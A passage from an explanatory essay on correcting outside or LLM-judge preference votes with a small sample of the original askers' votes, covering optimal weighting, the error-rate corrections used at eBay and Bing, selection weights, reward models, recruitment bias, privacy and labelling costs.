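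Suppose outsiders choose model A on 60 per cent of the 400 shared items and askers choose it on 56 per cent. Outsiders choose A on only 58 per cent of the large sample, so the shared items probably favour A by about two points. The simple correction subtracts the full two points from the askers' 56 per cent. If askers and outsiders often disagree, though, items that lead outsiders to choose A may not have the same effect on askers, and a smaller adjustment is safer. A weight of 0.68 subtracts 1.4 points and a weight of 0.38 subtracts 0.8.

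The weight with the lowest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\sigma_f^2}$$

where the covariance measures how closely askers' and outsiders' votes move together. The original example, with its 400 askers and 10,000 outside votes, then gives these results:

| Disagreement | Standard error, simple correction | Best weight | Standard error, weighted | Askers needed to match it without outsiders |
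|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.0 | 0.68 | 1.8 | 753 |
| 24% | 2.5 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 537 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 470 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 0.18 | 2.4 | 414 |

The outside votes are worth about 350 extra askers if outside labellers disagree with askers 15 per cent of the time, but only 14 if they disagree 40 per cent of the time. In the checks on Chatbot Arena and similar sites, experts disagreed with users on roughly 14 to 28 per cent of votes, so outside votes could be quite useful there. They would be nearly worthless for the personal preferences that language models predicted correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

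Collecting more outside votes barely helps. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error at 15 per cent disagreement would be 1.8 points. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that, with a large outside sample, the method reduces the number of askers needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two sets of votes. In the example, the reduction is 49 per cent at 15 per cent disagreement and 15 per cent at 30 per cent disagreement.

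A developer can also use their formulas to plan how many askers to recruit. Without outside votes, it would need about 1,220 askers to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a true preference of 54 per cent differs from 50. With 10,000 outside votes and the best weight, it would need about 660 askers at 15 per cent disagreement, or 1,050 at 30 per cent.

The developer usually has to estimate the best weight from the same shared items. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that one common way of calculating the variance then always makes the result look more precise than one based on askers alone, even if the outsiders voted at random. Such votes would appear to reduce the variance by about 5 per cent on average with 20 askers, but by only about 0.25 per cent with 400. A developer with very few askers should fix the weight in advance, perhaps from an earlier comparison.

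### Errors in each direction

Goldberg and colleagues at eBay had already corrected search scores in a related way. In *Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (2017), they measured how often cheap judges were right about relevant and irrelevant items separately, by having more accurate judges recheck a sample. If cheap judges accept a share $m_J$ of the results, the corrected share is

$$m_G = \frac{m_J - 1 + m_{JN}}{m_{JR} + m_{JN} - 1}$$

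where $m_{JR}$ is the share of relevant results that they correctly accept and $m_{JN}$ is the share of irrelevant results that they correctly reject. Suppose that they accept 60 per cent of a search engine's top results, and are right about 90 per cent of relevant results and 70 per cent of irrelevant ones. The corrected share is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50 per cent.

Goldberg and colleagues also included the uncertainty in these accuracy rates when comparing two search engines. In some comparisons at eBay, one engine had seemed significantly better before the correction but not after it.

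If the cheap judges are equally accurate about both engines' results, this formula can widen the gap between the engines but can't reverse it. If the judges favour one engine, the developer has to measure their accuracy on each engine's results separately. The simple correction avoids this problem in a direct comparison of two models because it measures the bias in the comparison itself.

### Which items to give to askers

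The developer may want to save scarce askers for the judgements that matter most. *Mix and Match* (2018) describes giving expensive, trusted judges the highly ranked documents that most affect a search system's score, and giving crowd workers the rest. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) discusses a plan to let a model decide the cases it is confident about and have people decide the others.

Either approach could save money, but the askers' items would no longer be a random sample, so the average gap on them would give the wrong correction. The developer can fix this by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. If askers label 20 per cent of the items the model is unsure about and 2 per cent of the others, each item they label from the second group should count ten times as much as one from the first.

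Every case must have some chance of being shown to the asker. If askers see only the doubtful cases, nobody will discover the mistakes that outsiders confidently make, such as assuming that "dog day afternoon meaning" must refer to the film.

### Correcting the data that train a model

Correcting the average doesn't correct the individual labels. Outsiders might favour A by ten points on personal advice and B by two points on code, and a single correction would hide both biases. If 400 askers were spread evenly over ten kinds of prompt, each kind would have only 40. At 15 per cent disagreement, the standard error of the gap for each kind would be about six points, so most biases would be too small to detect.

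Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method from averages to fitted models, including logistic regression. The corrected loss is the usual loss on the askers' labels plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the average loss on the large set of outside labels and the average loss on the outsiders' labels for the shared items. The Bradley-Terry scores on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena come from a form of logistic regression, so a developer could correct them this way.

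A reward model is harder to correct. It is a neural network with far more parameters than the developer has askers' labels, so the mathematical guarantees for logistic regression don't apply. It could memorise the askers' labels instead of learning how askers differ from outsiders. It would be safer to use a few hundred askers' labels to test the finished reward model on each kind of prompt, then collect more from askers where it does worst.

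### Recruitment, privacy and cost

The correction works only if the askers who label the shared items are typical of all askers. Google's researchers had to recruit people and ask them for queries. A company with its own chatbot can instead invite a random sample of users to judge two answers as soon as they ask a question, while they still remember what they wanted.

Many users will ignore the invitation. Suppose one in ten responds, those who respond favour model A four points less than outsiders do, and the other users agree with outsiders on average. The true gap between all users and outsiders is then 0.4 points. The corrected estimate would be 54 per cent instead of 57.6, an error larger than the standard error of 2.0. The developer should record the prompt that preceded each invitation and compare the prompts that drew a response with the rest, although this can't reveal every difference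 between users who responded and those who didn't.

Bing's method has a similar weakness, since most of its gold labels came from Microsoft employees. They may search differently from the public, and employees' high accuracy as labellers may be partly due to what they have in common with the searchers.

Privacy limits which prompts the developer can use. Human outsiders who judge the shared items must read what the askers wrote, so people will withhold questions about their health, money or families. The sample would then leave out many of the prompts where outsiders are most likely to be wrong. A rubric can make this worse, because an asker who explains why they need an answer may reveal more than the prompt did.

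With an LLM labeller, the correction needs only the asker's vote and the model's vote on the same item, so no other person has to read the conversation. Users would still need to agree to this use of their data, and the company would have to store it safely. Thomas and colleagues suggested using models to label private collections that human assessors aren't allowed to see, but they hadn't tested whether this works.

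Outside votes can also cost more than they save. In the example with 15 per cent disagreement, the developer needs 10,400 outside votes, including those on the shared items, to avoid collecting labels from about 350 askers. This saves money only if an asker's label costs at least 29 times as much as an outsider's. With 2,000 outside votes instead of 10,000, the figure falls to about nine times. If a model provides the outside votes at a twentieth of a crowd worker's price, as at Bing, the 10,000 votes pay off once an asker's label costs about one and a half times as much as a crowd worker's.

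Askers' labels can be cheaper than outsiders'. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, a chatbot user's label cost less than half as much as a Mechanical Turk worker's. A company whose users provide cheaper labels should ask them first, and use outsiders for facts that users can't check or for prompts whose writers don't respond.

The usual alternative for search collections is also slow. Soboroff reports that judging a typical TREC track takes about six contractors two to four weeks, plus training and supervision. But a small set of askers' labels has to be replaced regularly. The four-point gap in the example applies to one pair of models and one group of outside labellers, so a developer who changes either model or the labellers has to measure it again. Microsoft also found that its gold labels became too easy as language models improved, and had to keep building harder sets to tell good labellers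 apart.
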